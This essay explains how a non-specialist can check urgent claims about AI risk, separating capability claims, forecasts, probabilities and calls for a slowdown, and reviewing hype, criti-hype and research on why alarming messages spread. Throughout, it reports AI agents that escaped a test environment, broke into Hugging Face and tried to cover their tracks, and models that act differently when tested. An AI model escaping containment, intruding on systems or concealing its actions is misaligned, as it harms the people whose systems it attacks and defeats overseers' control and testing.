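# How a non-specialist can check urgent claims about AI risk and capability

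## Urgent claims about AI and why an outsider struggles to check them

In September 2026 the leaders of four of the largest AI companies called for slower AI development because they feared that AI could soon do enormous damage. Within days, other computer scientists replied that they saw no basis for talk of imminent extinction. Both groups included people with long experience in the field, and a reader with no technical training had no obvious way to choose between them. Most urgent claims about AI put outsiders in a similar position. Someone who seems knowledgeable says that AI may soon surpass or destroy humanity, and that little time remains.

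The four leaders all spoke on Saturday, 12 September. That morning Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed about an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that evening. The public was already alarmed because Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic days earlier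 with a warning that reached more than 100 million people, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

Others were unmoved. Senén Barro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, said at the briefing covered in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) that nobody currently has grounds to claim that we are on the brink of an existential risk. Hank Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, called the "cinematic version" of the danger "very much overblown" in ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta resisted the idea of a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Constantin's *Trump waves off AI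 extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reported that President Donald Trump had no concerns about extinction.

### The basic terms

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system can be capable without being aligned, as in the Hugging Face break-in. According to ABC11's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), OpenAI's models were trying to complete a test when they escaped a closed testing environment, and about 700 agents then hacked Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks. The agents had the skill to do this, but nobody wanted them to. Amodei fears agents that are more skilled but no better aligned.

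Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) expects such machines eventually but does not think they exist yet.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control of their affairs. One survey of AI researchers, which Alexander (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, used the wording "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

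"Existential risk" is much narrower than "catastrophe", and the difference matters in reading the September statements. The worry Amodei gave a timeframe for was that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, though he added that the damage could keep growing from there. Barro denied only that an existential risk is upon us, and he thinks AI is already capable enough to cause real concern about cybersecurity, so the two barely disagree on those points.

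### Four kinds of statement in one warning

A single warning often mixes four kinds of statement, and different evidence bears on each.

A capability claim is a statement about what an AI system can do now, under stated conditions. For example, Amodei claims in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. The facts that would settle this already exist. Somebody could count the code, ask how much engineers had to repair, and compare companies. Independent tests and the experience of ordinary users can also provide evidence for or against capability claims.

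"In 6–12 months a swarm of agents could take over the internet" is a forecast. Anyone can check a forecast afterwards if it has a date and a criterion for having happened. Before the date, the useful evidence is the recent trend and the forecaster's past record. Amodei's window, March to September 2027, is clear enough, but the forecast lacks a clear criterion. Amodei wrote of a "worry" that a swarm "could be capable" of seizing the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller. If no botnet appears by September 2027, Amodei may still have been right about what agents could have done, and only a test of the agents' abilities could settle that.

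In a post that Marcus reproduces, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". This figure has no upper limit, so 11% and 80% both fit it. Nobody can look up how often such an event happens, so the evidence has to come from the reasoning behind the number and the steps that would lead to the disaster. Waiting to see what happens hardly helps. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance, so finding everyone still alive in 2036 would do little to show whose estimate was better.

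The demand for action comes last, in this case that companies improve their models more slowly. Whether the extra time would make AI safer and whether rivals would also slow down are factual questions. Amodei thinks that a year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, but concedes that American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. David Sacks, a former Trump official, answered that a slowdown simply lets adversaries catch up. How much benefit to give up for how much safety is a value judgement that measurement can't settle.

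People can accept some of these statements and reject others without contradicting themselves. Hoffmann does not believe that AI by itself threatens humanity now, but thinks a slowdown would be useful for studying what to do when AI writes software faster than people can verify it. Dan Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern University, shares Hoffmann's view of the near-term threat but stresses that "a pause has cost". Hubinger thinks the technology may kill everyone and works at a company that builds it. A reader who finds the Hugging Face incident well documented has therefore learned something about present capability and misalignment, but would need separate arguments to accept the 10% figure or the case for a slowdown.

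### What stands in the outsider's way

AI companies hold much of the best evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 independent experts, the widest effort of its kind. According to CADE's summary of the report, *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, developers often keep key information to themselves, and tests before a model's release do not always predict how it will behave afterwards. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* mentions another problem for testers, which is that models can change their behaviour according to context. Universities cannot easily fill the gap. Barro said that academic research has fallen out of step with the most advanced AI for lack of investment, and that company secrecy makes it hard to know what is going on. A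 sceptical professor may therefore be judging from weaker systems than the ones that frighten insiders, who may be relying on evidence that nobody else can inspect.

Some information does reach the public. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the Hugging Face incident. Amodei's first proposal would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes as offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Until such evaluators report, the public still has to take a good deal on trust.

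Experts also disagree widely. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Sauvik Das, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI and cybersecurity, told ABC News that there was not yet a compelling account of how extinction could materially happen, and that shortages of chips and good data hold the models back. Peter Slattery of MIT gave the danger some credence but was unsure whether AI can drive its own improvement in a loop. Appealing to the majority does not help much. Linna said that most experts think AI is many breakthroughs away from being a real threat to humanity, yet over half of the researchers in the survey that Alexander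 quotes gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. These statements can both be true, because a person may think a danger is distant and still give it a one in ten chance.

Even intelligent people with mathematical training struggle to check these claims. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes the arguments as layered, with the objections that first come to mind at the bottom, then the common replies to them, then the replies to those, and so on. Gowers, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, recorded a three-hour conversation in January 2025 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for warning about AI risk. Gowers later judged that nearly everything said on the sceptical side had come from the bottom layer, and after much more reading was still too uncertain to urge any position on others.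 Someone who stops at the first good objection, or at the first good reply to it, will be more confident than Gowers despite knowing less.

Nobody can observe the outcome in advance, either. There are no earlier cases of human extinction to count, and if it happened, nobody would be left to correct the estimate. People look at smaller incidents instead, but the same incident can support more than one accurate reading. For example, Amodei treats the Hugging Face break-in as a preview of something far worse, while a sceptic can reply that no one was hurt and that, as ABC11 reported, the testers had deliberately removed safeguards to find the system's limits.

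Warnings about AI are also hard to check because people may act on them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If so, a warning may lead people to take precautions that prevent the disaster, and the warning will then look the same as a false alarm.

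Knowledge in this field also goes out of date within months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote, in a passage quoted by the law firm Wiggin, that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at current rates or "accelerate dramatically". By September, Amodei was reporting that an acceleration had begun. He had also changed his position on slowing down. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Gowers drafted an essay around the start of September, but had discarded it and started again by mid-October because events had overtaken it. An expert's sound assessment of last year's models can therefore mislead someone who applies it to this year's. A warning can also be out of date if a company has since fixed the fault that prompted it.

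### Two errors, and an order for the checks

A person who hears an urgent warning can go wrong by believing a false alarm or by dismissing a true one. A false alarm could lead to a pause, which Linna points out would hinder breakthroughs. If AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, as Amodei expects, people would die because of a needless delay. False alarms also erode trust. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complained that some of the loudest voices of 2023–2024 had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, and had made a backlash inevitable. Dismissing a true alarm means losing time to act, and if the risk is existential, there is no second chance. Governments face the same choice on a larger scale. Perfect evidence may not arrive in time, but acting on too little carries its own risks. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* takes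 its title from Bengio and colleagues' name for this problem.

Without looking at any evidence, a reader can avoid missing a real warning by believing all of them, or avoid falling for a false alarm by believing none. Demanding more proof makes the reader less likely to accept a false alarm but more likely to dismiss a real warning. Only better information about the particular claim can reduce both errors together.

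The checks below are a way to get that information. They apply to reassurance as much as to alarm, since Trump's lack of concern also implies a probability of catastrophe, though a very low one. They also apply to the charge that the warnings are marketing, which is a claim about motives and needs evidence too. Their order matters because a forecast usually rests on a claim about what AI can do now, and a probability of catastrophe usually rests on several forecasts.

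1. Find the exact words and the original source. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, opened with a takeover of the internet "in as little as six months"; the essay had a worry about 6–12 months.
2. Ask what the speaker is in a position to know, and what the speaker stands to gain or lose. Anthropic, for instance, was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.
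3. Check what the AI system has actually done, under what conditions, and who else has confirmed it.
4. Check whether the forecast has a date and a criterion, and how well the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.
5. Ask which catastrophe the probability refers to, over what period, and what reasoning produced the number.
6. Decide what to do while the evidence is still incomplete, weighing the cost of each error.

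## How existential warnings differ from commercial hype

Commercial hype exaggerates a product's benefits or prospects to attract buyers, investors or attention. A seller and a person who fears extinction usually want different things from the listener, and the listener can check their claims at different times. They can still sound alike, because both say that AI is about to change everything and that people should act soon. Some critics therefore treat existential warnings as another sales technique.

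Calling a claim "hype" also implies that the speaker exaggerated, while a warning may turn out to be accurate. The table compares typical cases, and many real texts fall between the two columns.

| Feature | Commercial hype | Existential warning |
|---|---|---|
| What the speaker promises or threatens | A benefit to the buyer, such as income or saved time | Extinction or permanent loss of control, for everyone |
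| Who should do what | Customers should buy, investors should invest | Developers should slow down, governments should intervene |
| Source of the urgency | Fear of missing out while others get ahead | A closing window, after which precautions no longer work |
| Reversibility | The buyer can usually cancel or switch | Nobody can undo the outcome |
| How soon anyone can test the claim | Often at once, by trying the product | The outcome only afterwards; some of the steps towards it now |
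| Apparent interest of the speaker | Sales, investment or attention | Varies: some speakers sell AI, others have no product |
| Penalty for being wrong | Lawsuits, refunds and government orders | Mostly loss of reputation |

Existential warnings and commercial hype are easy to confuse because both come with a deadline, but they differ in what one person loses by waiting while everyone else acts. A person who is slow to buy a useful product loses an advantage to competitors. If the rest of the world heeds an existential warning, the one person who ignores it is as safe as everyone else, and anyone who heeds it alone gains almost nothing. No private purchase protects against extinction, so a warning that ends by recommending one has become a commercial claim.

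A warning is more important to check if the disaster would be irreversible, but irreversibility doesn't affect how likely the disaster is. A pause on AI development meant to prevent the disaster can also do permanent harm if it delays a cure.

A customer can test a claim about an AI program by giving the program a task and checking the result. A warning of human extinction cannot be tested this way, but the claims about present AI systems on which it rests can be. Readers also often cannot tell what interest a speaker has in giving a warning, whereas an advertiser plainly wants to sell something.

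### What sellers must be able to prove

In the United States, the difference in penalties is partly legal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), which polices advertising, reaffirmed in a policy statement that advertisers need a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. Later proof does not remove the liability, so an advertiser can break the rule with a true claim, although the FTC may then decide that the case is not worth bringing. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes the required basis as "competent and reliable evidence".

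Workado, for example, advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing on general-purpose writing found that it was 53 percent accurate, barely better than a coin toss. Workado had said that it developed the tool on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing effectively. The FTC's final order forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has good evidence when it makes them. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

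Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counted more than a dozen similar cases that the FTC began in 2025 against companies accused of exaggerating or inventing AI capabilities. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an "Active Listening" service. The firms had told customers that the service targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by people's smart devices. According to DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, the FTC said that the service did not listen to anyone and consisted of email lists from data brokers, resold at a markup.

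The rule has limits. Air AI, accused of misleading small businesses about how much they would earn, agreed to an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because the operators could not pay, and they owe $50,000. The agency has also narrowed its aims. According to DiResta, it dropped an order against Rytr, a writing service, because possible misuse by customers did not make the tool illegal, but it continued to pursue false claims about what AI products can do. The duty to substantiate also applies mainly to claims about the present. Fleischaker advises companies that saying "we are working on" a feature may carry a different risk from saying the product already has it. A company that advertises 98 percent accuracy needs test results, while one that predicts its AI will transform medicine has much more freedom, so a good deal of hype about the future also falls outside the rule.

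No comparable rule covers warnings. Amodei did not need evidence on file before he wrote that a swarm of agents might take over the internet. He may have had very good evidence, but no regulator had to see it, so readers must do the checking that the FTC does for advertisements. The gap exists for good reason, because people often give useful warnings before the evidence is complete, and requiring proof first would silence true warnings along with false ones.

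Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale is an odd exception, a commercial document that warns of existential risk. A company selling shares must tell investors about the risks, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and Anthropic used 93 of its filing's 335 pages to do so. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among them. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

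Shareholders may later sue a company that leaves a risk out of such a document, while listing an extra risk does the company little harm. So the filing is decent evidence that Anthropic considers the danger worth disclosing, but poor evidence of how probable the danger is. The filing is also a sales document. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presents its share offering as a step towards reducing the risks of AI.

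### A sales pitch and an urgent essay

Two short texts that appeared on the same web page in February 2026 illustrate the comparison. One is a profile of OthersideAI, a company that sells writing software. The other is *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that the company's chief executive, Matt Shumer, addressed to friends and family outside the industry.

The profile describes the company as building "the most advanced autocomplete tools in the world" and its HyperWrite program as the leading browser extension of its kind. It promises quality and asks readers only to use the product. It sets no deadline, and a disappointed user can uninstall the program in a minute. Anyone could test the claims immediately if the profile explained how it measures "advanced" and "leading", but it doesn't. The sales text was also well out of date, since it names GPT-3 as an example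 of the AI behind the tools, while Shumer's essay on the same page recommends GPT-5.2.

Shumer begins with February 2020, when talk of a distant virus sounded excessive, and suggests that AI is at a similar point in "something much, much bigger than Covid". Shumer warns of a threat to jobs, thinks no work done on a computer is safe in the medium term, and doesn't mention extinction. By the first row of the table, then, the essay is a serious warning but not an existential one.

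Shumer's advice is closer to an advertisement. He urges readers to pay $20 a month for a leading AI model, practise with it for an hour a day, and follow him on X for advice about which model is best. The essay also advises them to build up savings and be careful with debt, which doesn't benefit AI companies. The urgency comes mostly from competition and plays on the fear of missing out. Shumer describes a "brief window" in which an employee who uses AI can outshine colleagues who don't, and adds that the advantage disappears once everybody has caught on. Most of the advice is easy to reverse, since a reader can cancel a subscription.

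Part of Shumer's essay can be tested. Shumer writes that "we're not making predictions", because AI has already taken over the technical part of the job. This is a capability claim about one person's work at a software company, and other programmers can compare it with their own experience. The extension to law, medicine and accounting is a forecast. Shumer thought the capability for massive disruption "could be here" by the end of 2026, now only weeks away, but "could" and "capability" leave room to argue about whether it arrived. Shumer is open about running an AI start-up and investing in the field. Readers can take that interest into account, but it doesn't show whether the forecast is right, and no regulator will ask for the evidence behind the forecast if it is wrong.

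Brown, in *AI Industry's Big Flaw*, read Shumer's essay as a rallying cry to adopt AI faster, while QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) suggests that others found it frightening. Both reactions make sense because the essay described a threat, as a warning would, and also made the kind of requests found in a sales pitch.

### Criti-hype: criticism that believes the brochure

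Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a product's inflated claims and objects only to the results. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with a favourite example of the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta tells investors that its technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray accepts that claim and disagrees only about whether the technology is good or bad. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, with Vinsel as a guest, applied the idea to warnings that AI could cause human extinction.

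Readers can apply Vinsel's point by asking where a critic learned what the technology can do. If the only source is the company that sells it, the criticism is no better supported than the company's advertising. Amodei's statement that AI progress has become "drastically faster" rests largely on what Anthropic sees in its own work, so anyone who repeats it in alarm without a second source is doing what Vinsel describes. But outside researchers reported on the Hugging Face break-in, so a warning based on it does not depend on anyone's marketing.

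The best reply to Vinsel is that sellers sometimes tell the truth. If a product can do what its maker says, a critic who believed the maker without checking still started from a correct premise. A reader who sees a charge of criti-hype should therefore look for independent evidence of the capability, rather than treat the charge as evidence that the capability is missing.

Vinsel also complains, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that critics who deplore the present harms of technology often go on to study emerging inventions that hardly anyone uses and that have not yet hurt anybody. This is a fair criticism of how some academics spend their time, but it is a weak objection to a warning about AI systems that have already broken into a company. A technology can also do harm today and carry a larger risk later.

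### Deep hype: promises with no due date

With ordinary hype, expectations rise, the product disappoints, and attention moves on. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task that a human can, has escaped this cycle, and calls the result "deep hype". Its promoters promise that AGI will transform civilisation at some vague later time, so nobody can prove them wrong yet, and investment continues.

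The mechanism depends on several uncertainties at once. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will arrive, what it will be worth and what effects it will have, including whether it endangers humanity. Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, which are scenarios, metaphors and prototypes that people take seriously because they come from scientists and engineers. Uncertainty doesn't protect a narrowly defined product such as insulin in this way, because everyone can see if it fails. On this account, the extinction risk helps investors because they can present a huge, risky investment as a moral duty to steer a dangerous technology.

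This describes well why an undated promise is hard to disprove, and it applies equally to undated threats. No number of quiet years can disprove "AI will eventually destroy us." But many current warnings have dates. Amodei's window for the swarm closes in September 2027, and a forecast due in months can soon be checked, even if its wording leaves room for dispute about the result.

Belsunces Gonçalves, writing in 2025, also assumes part of the conclusion by calling the promises inflated partly on the grounds that AGI lacked technical feasibility. Judging what a machine can do takes engineering evidence, which a study of statements by AI leaders and investors cannot supply, and that evidence has changed since. In October 2026, Ortutay described AI systems that solve problems beyond human capacity in a report for the Associated Press. Attracting money also doesn't show that a vision is false,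 since investors would have profited from an accurate forecast of the internet.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They think we can only judge how plausible such futures are, not prove or disprove them. That seems right for a whole scenario that ends in extinction, but less so for its steps. People can test whether AI agents can break into a company's systems or copy themselves to another computer. The same limit applies to reassurance, since nobody can prove that the future will be safe. The three researchers searched for papers in September 2024, so we can't use their review to judge the arguments of 2026.

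### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

A third critique draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished speech that aims at mutual understanding from speech that merely steers other people. Someone speaking honestly to reach understanding makes three claims that a listener may challenge: that what they say is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms that apply. The paper *Talking existential risk into being* tests the extinction argument against all three and finds fault on each. It takes the argument to be that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could wipe out humanity if nobody controls it.

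The paper's argument that the claim is false is philosophical. People who expect intelligent machines assume that intelligence arises from the physical workings of the brain, so engineers could reproduce it in another material. The paper argues that this attributes to the brain what only a whole person can do, such as see and think, and that it is like saying a poem consists of ink rather than stanzas. On this view, intelligence belongs to living beings with bodies who share a world with others, and the idea of a machine more intelligent than us is confused.

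Even if that is correct, the danger may still be real, because it depends on what a system does, not on whether it understands anything in the human sense. A chess program can beat its opponent whether or not it thinks, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers did so whether or not they had an inner life. The paper acknowledges that AI would be an existential risk if people put it in charge of nuclear weapons. So the dispute should be about what AI systems can do and what people let them control.

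On truthfulness, *Talking existential risk into being* points to speakers who profit from the technology they warn about. Sam Altman voiced fears about AGI while running a company whose mission is to build it, and OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law while Altman publicly called for regulation. This is a reason to examine such people's claims more closely. But the paper acknowledges that nobody can know what the speakers are thinking and that some of them probably believe what they say. A speaker's sincerity also doesn't determine whether a warning is true, since a cynical salesman may describe a real danger and an honest researcher may be mistaken.

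The third test concerns who sets the terms. According to the paper, the argument leans on Western legal ideas and on longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. It also draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them in poorer countries, where workers have labelled data for low pay. These are serious complaints about whom AI harms and who gets a say. But people don't need to accept longtermism to care about the warning. If AI might kill everyone within ten years, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic fears, the victims would be people alive now, in poor countries as well as rich ones. The test can help readers judge whether a proposed remedy is fair, but not whether the danger exists.

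### Why style cannot settle the question

Tone alone is not enough to identify a claim as hype. In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied the websites of six chatbots, statements by prominent technology figures, and coverage in the *New York Times*. Bareis lists devices that recur in hype, such as playing hope against fear, presenting a choice between redemption and doom, and telling people they will miss their chance if they don't act now. But Bareis defines hype as the circulation of a value that is, among other things, exaggerated and implausible. Someone therefore has to establish that a claim is implausible before the definition applies, and calling the claim hype doesn't establish that.

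People also announce real emergencies in this language. An official who orders a town to evacuate before a flood will mention the danger and how little time is left, and will probably leave out the qualifications. As Shumer recalls, some people who sounded overwrought about the virus in February 2020 were right. But this doesn't show that AI resembles Covid, and the AI warnings of 2023 and 2024 that Amodei found poorly supported were also urgent.

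Tone is a weak clue to whether a warning is true. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of true warnings and 80% of false ones use urgent language. Urgent language is then about 1.1 times as likely in a true warning as in a false one (90 divided by 80), a figure called the likelihood ratio. A reader who gave the warning a 10% chance of being true before noticing its tone should now give it about 11%. If the two percentages were swapped, so that false warnings were more often urgent, the estimate would fall to about 9%.

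A claim made in sober language is no more reliable than a dramatic one. "98 percent accurate" sounds undramatic, but according to the FTC it was false. Anthropic's filing lists existential risk in the same legal prose as the possibility of key staff leaving, which makes the risk sound manageable but does not reduce it.

People who dismiss AI warnings also use rhetorical devices. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Shumer got right*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) first grant Shumer one point, then call the rest irresponsible, starting with the tone. But a forecast can be accurate even if its tone is irresponsible. Bareis describes Altman as using a company blog to "preach his gospel", and Hank Hoffmann, the Chicago computer scientist, spoke of a "cinematic version" of the danger. Comparing a fear to religion or film makes it look childish before anyone has examined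 it. Shumer similarly dismisses the other side when he writes that people who still doubt AI's progress either haven't used current models, are judging by old ones, or have a reason to play it down. Some doubters surely fit that description, but a reader who accepts it as a general rule would have a reason to ignore all of them.

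## Why alarming claims about AI spread

Urgent language helps a warning spread, but it is a poor guide to whether the warning is true. Researchers have measured how much it helps on social media, in a newspaper and in the laboratory, mostly with topics other than AI. The effects are modest, and wording alone cannot explain why one warning about AI gets a hundred times as many views as another.

### Emotional words and negative headlines

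The best-known measurement, *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017), is based on 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. The researchers counted the words in each tweet, such as "hate", that were on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional words. Each extra word went with about 20% more retweets (19% for gun control, 17% for same-sex marriage, 24% for climate change). For gun control and climate change, the increase was larger among people who shared the politics of the tweet's author.

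Nobody assigned the words at random, so tweets with more of them may differ in other ways too. Burton, Cruz and Hahn objected in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that correlational statistics are badly suited to such noisy data. The finding has since held up, though the effect was smaller. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, with a plan registered in advance and, according to the preprint, a sample of about 849,000. They found 15% more shares per word, and 12% when they pooled the available studies. Brady led both the original study and the replication, and the replication is also correlational, so it can't show that the words cause the extra shares.

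Headline tests give better evidence of cause, because a website can randomly show visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) studied the headlines of Upworthy, a pioneer of click-bait. According to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, adding negative words to headlines in randomised tests raised the share of people who clicked, whatever the story was about.

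The evidence on sharing stories is more mixed than the evidence on clicking on them. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* covers more than 800,000 posts by large American news outlets. Each negative word was associated with 5–8% more shares in three of the four sets of posts, but with about 2% fewer in the fourth, which was conservative outlets on Facebook. Positive words were associated with fewer shares in all four sets.

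*What Makes Online Content Viral?* (Berger and Milkman, 2011) found that positive articles were shared more than negative ones. The study followed 6,956 *New York Times* articles over three months of 2008 to see which reached the newspaper's most e-mailed list. Most readers sent articles to friends and relatives, and people may choose more cheerful things for them than for strangers.

Berger and Milkman also had people rate 2,566 of the articles for particular emotions. An article one standard deviation above average for anger was 34% more likely to make the list. The figure was 30% for awe and 21% for anxiety, while sadness made an article 16% less likely to make the list. They attribute the difference to arousal, meaning that anger, awe and anxiety stir people to act and sadness does not. In one of their experiments, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those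 who read the more infuriating version rated their willingness to share it 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the milder version. The experiment was small, and it measured only what people said they would do.

A warning that a few companies are about to build something that could kill everyone can provoke anxiety, anger and awe at once. But people don't share only what upsets them, since practical usefulness raised an article's chances of being shared as much as awe did.

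### Whether fear persuades

Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a danger. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). With an effect of this size, a randomly chosen person who saw the frightening message would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

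Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals worked better when the message also told people that they could do what it recommended, or that doing it would help. They also worked better for one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Some researchers disagree and think that frightening messages make people defensive and rarely work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes this long dispute. Evidence about behaviour is also limited in some areas. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes, intentions and word of mouth, but only one study measured what people did. In that study, the frightening version made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

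Fear appeals work best when they offer people an effective step they can take, such as getting a vaccine. Warnings of extinction usually don't, and few readers could noticeably change the outcome alone. Such warnings therefore probably change what people think and talk about more than what they do. Matt Shumer's essay, by contrast, gave frightened readers an easy first step, which was to buy a $20 subscription.

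### How a risk grows or shrinks in public

In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed the social amplification of risk framework to explain why some small hazards cause a public outcry while some large ones cause hardly any. *Media, Trust in Government, and Risk Perception of COVID-19* and *Media amplification under the floodlight* outline this process.

1. Something happens, or somebody reports a harmful effect. An event that seems to reveal a new kind of danger is a "signal event".
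2. People pick out some features of the event and interpret them in the light of what they already understand.
3. They pass on their interpretation. Each person, group or news organisation that receives it, filters it and sends it further is an "amplification station".
4. The reactions cause "ripple effects" well beyond the original harm, such as lawsuits, higher insurance costs or loss of trust in institutions.

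The break-in at Hugging Face fits these steps. Dario Amodei and the sceptics stressed different features of it, newspapers and social media accounts passed on both versions, and company leaders later called for a slowdown.

*Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* lists four things that tend to strengthen a risk message as it spreads: a large volume of information, disputes between experts, dramatisation, and the symbolic associations of the words and images. When a professor tries to calm the public by rebutting an extinction warning, the audience also learns that experts disagree about extinction, and may come away more worried even if the professor is right.

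The same process can make a risk look smaller than it is, so public calm isn't evidence of safety. Some effects of alarming coverage can also last longer than others. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how heavy coverage of genetically modified food, prompted by unpublished research, made people see more risk and less benefit. When the coverage declined, the heightened fear seemed to decline too, but people's view of the benefits stayed low for at least a year.

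*The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of this work, calls the approach a conceptual framework rather than a theory. The framework helps an observer list what to look for, but it can fit almost any result, because any risk can be described as amplified if it alarms the public and attenuated if it doesn't. It also can't show whether the public's reaction to AI is too strong, because that would require knowing the size of the risk, which is in dispute.

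### What extinction messages do to an audience

Two recent studies tested messages about AI, and their results seem to conflict. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

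The four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand AI regulation. They also take extinction seriously, so the result did not favour their own concerns. But the method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still be persuasive. Nobody checked whether respondents later signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

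They argue that people push away reminders of death, an idea from terror management theory, but this explanation is less well supported than their ranking. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested three of the theory's predictions about fear appeals that mention death and found support for none. A simpler possibility is that people find it easier to picture losing a job than the end of humanity.

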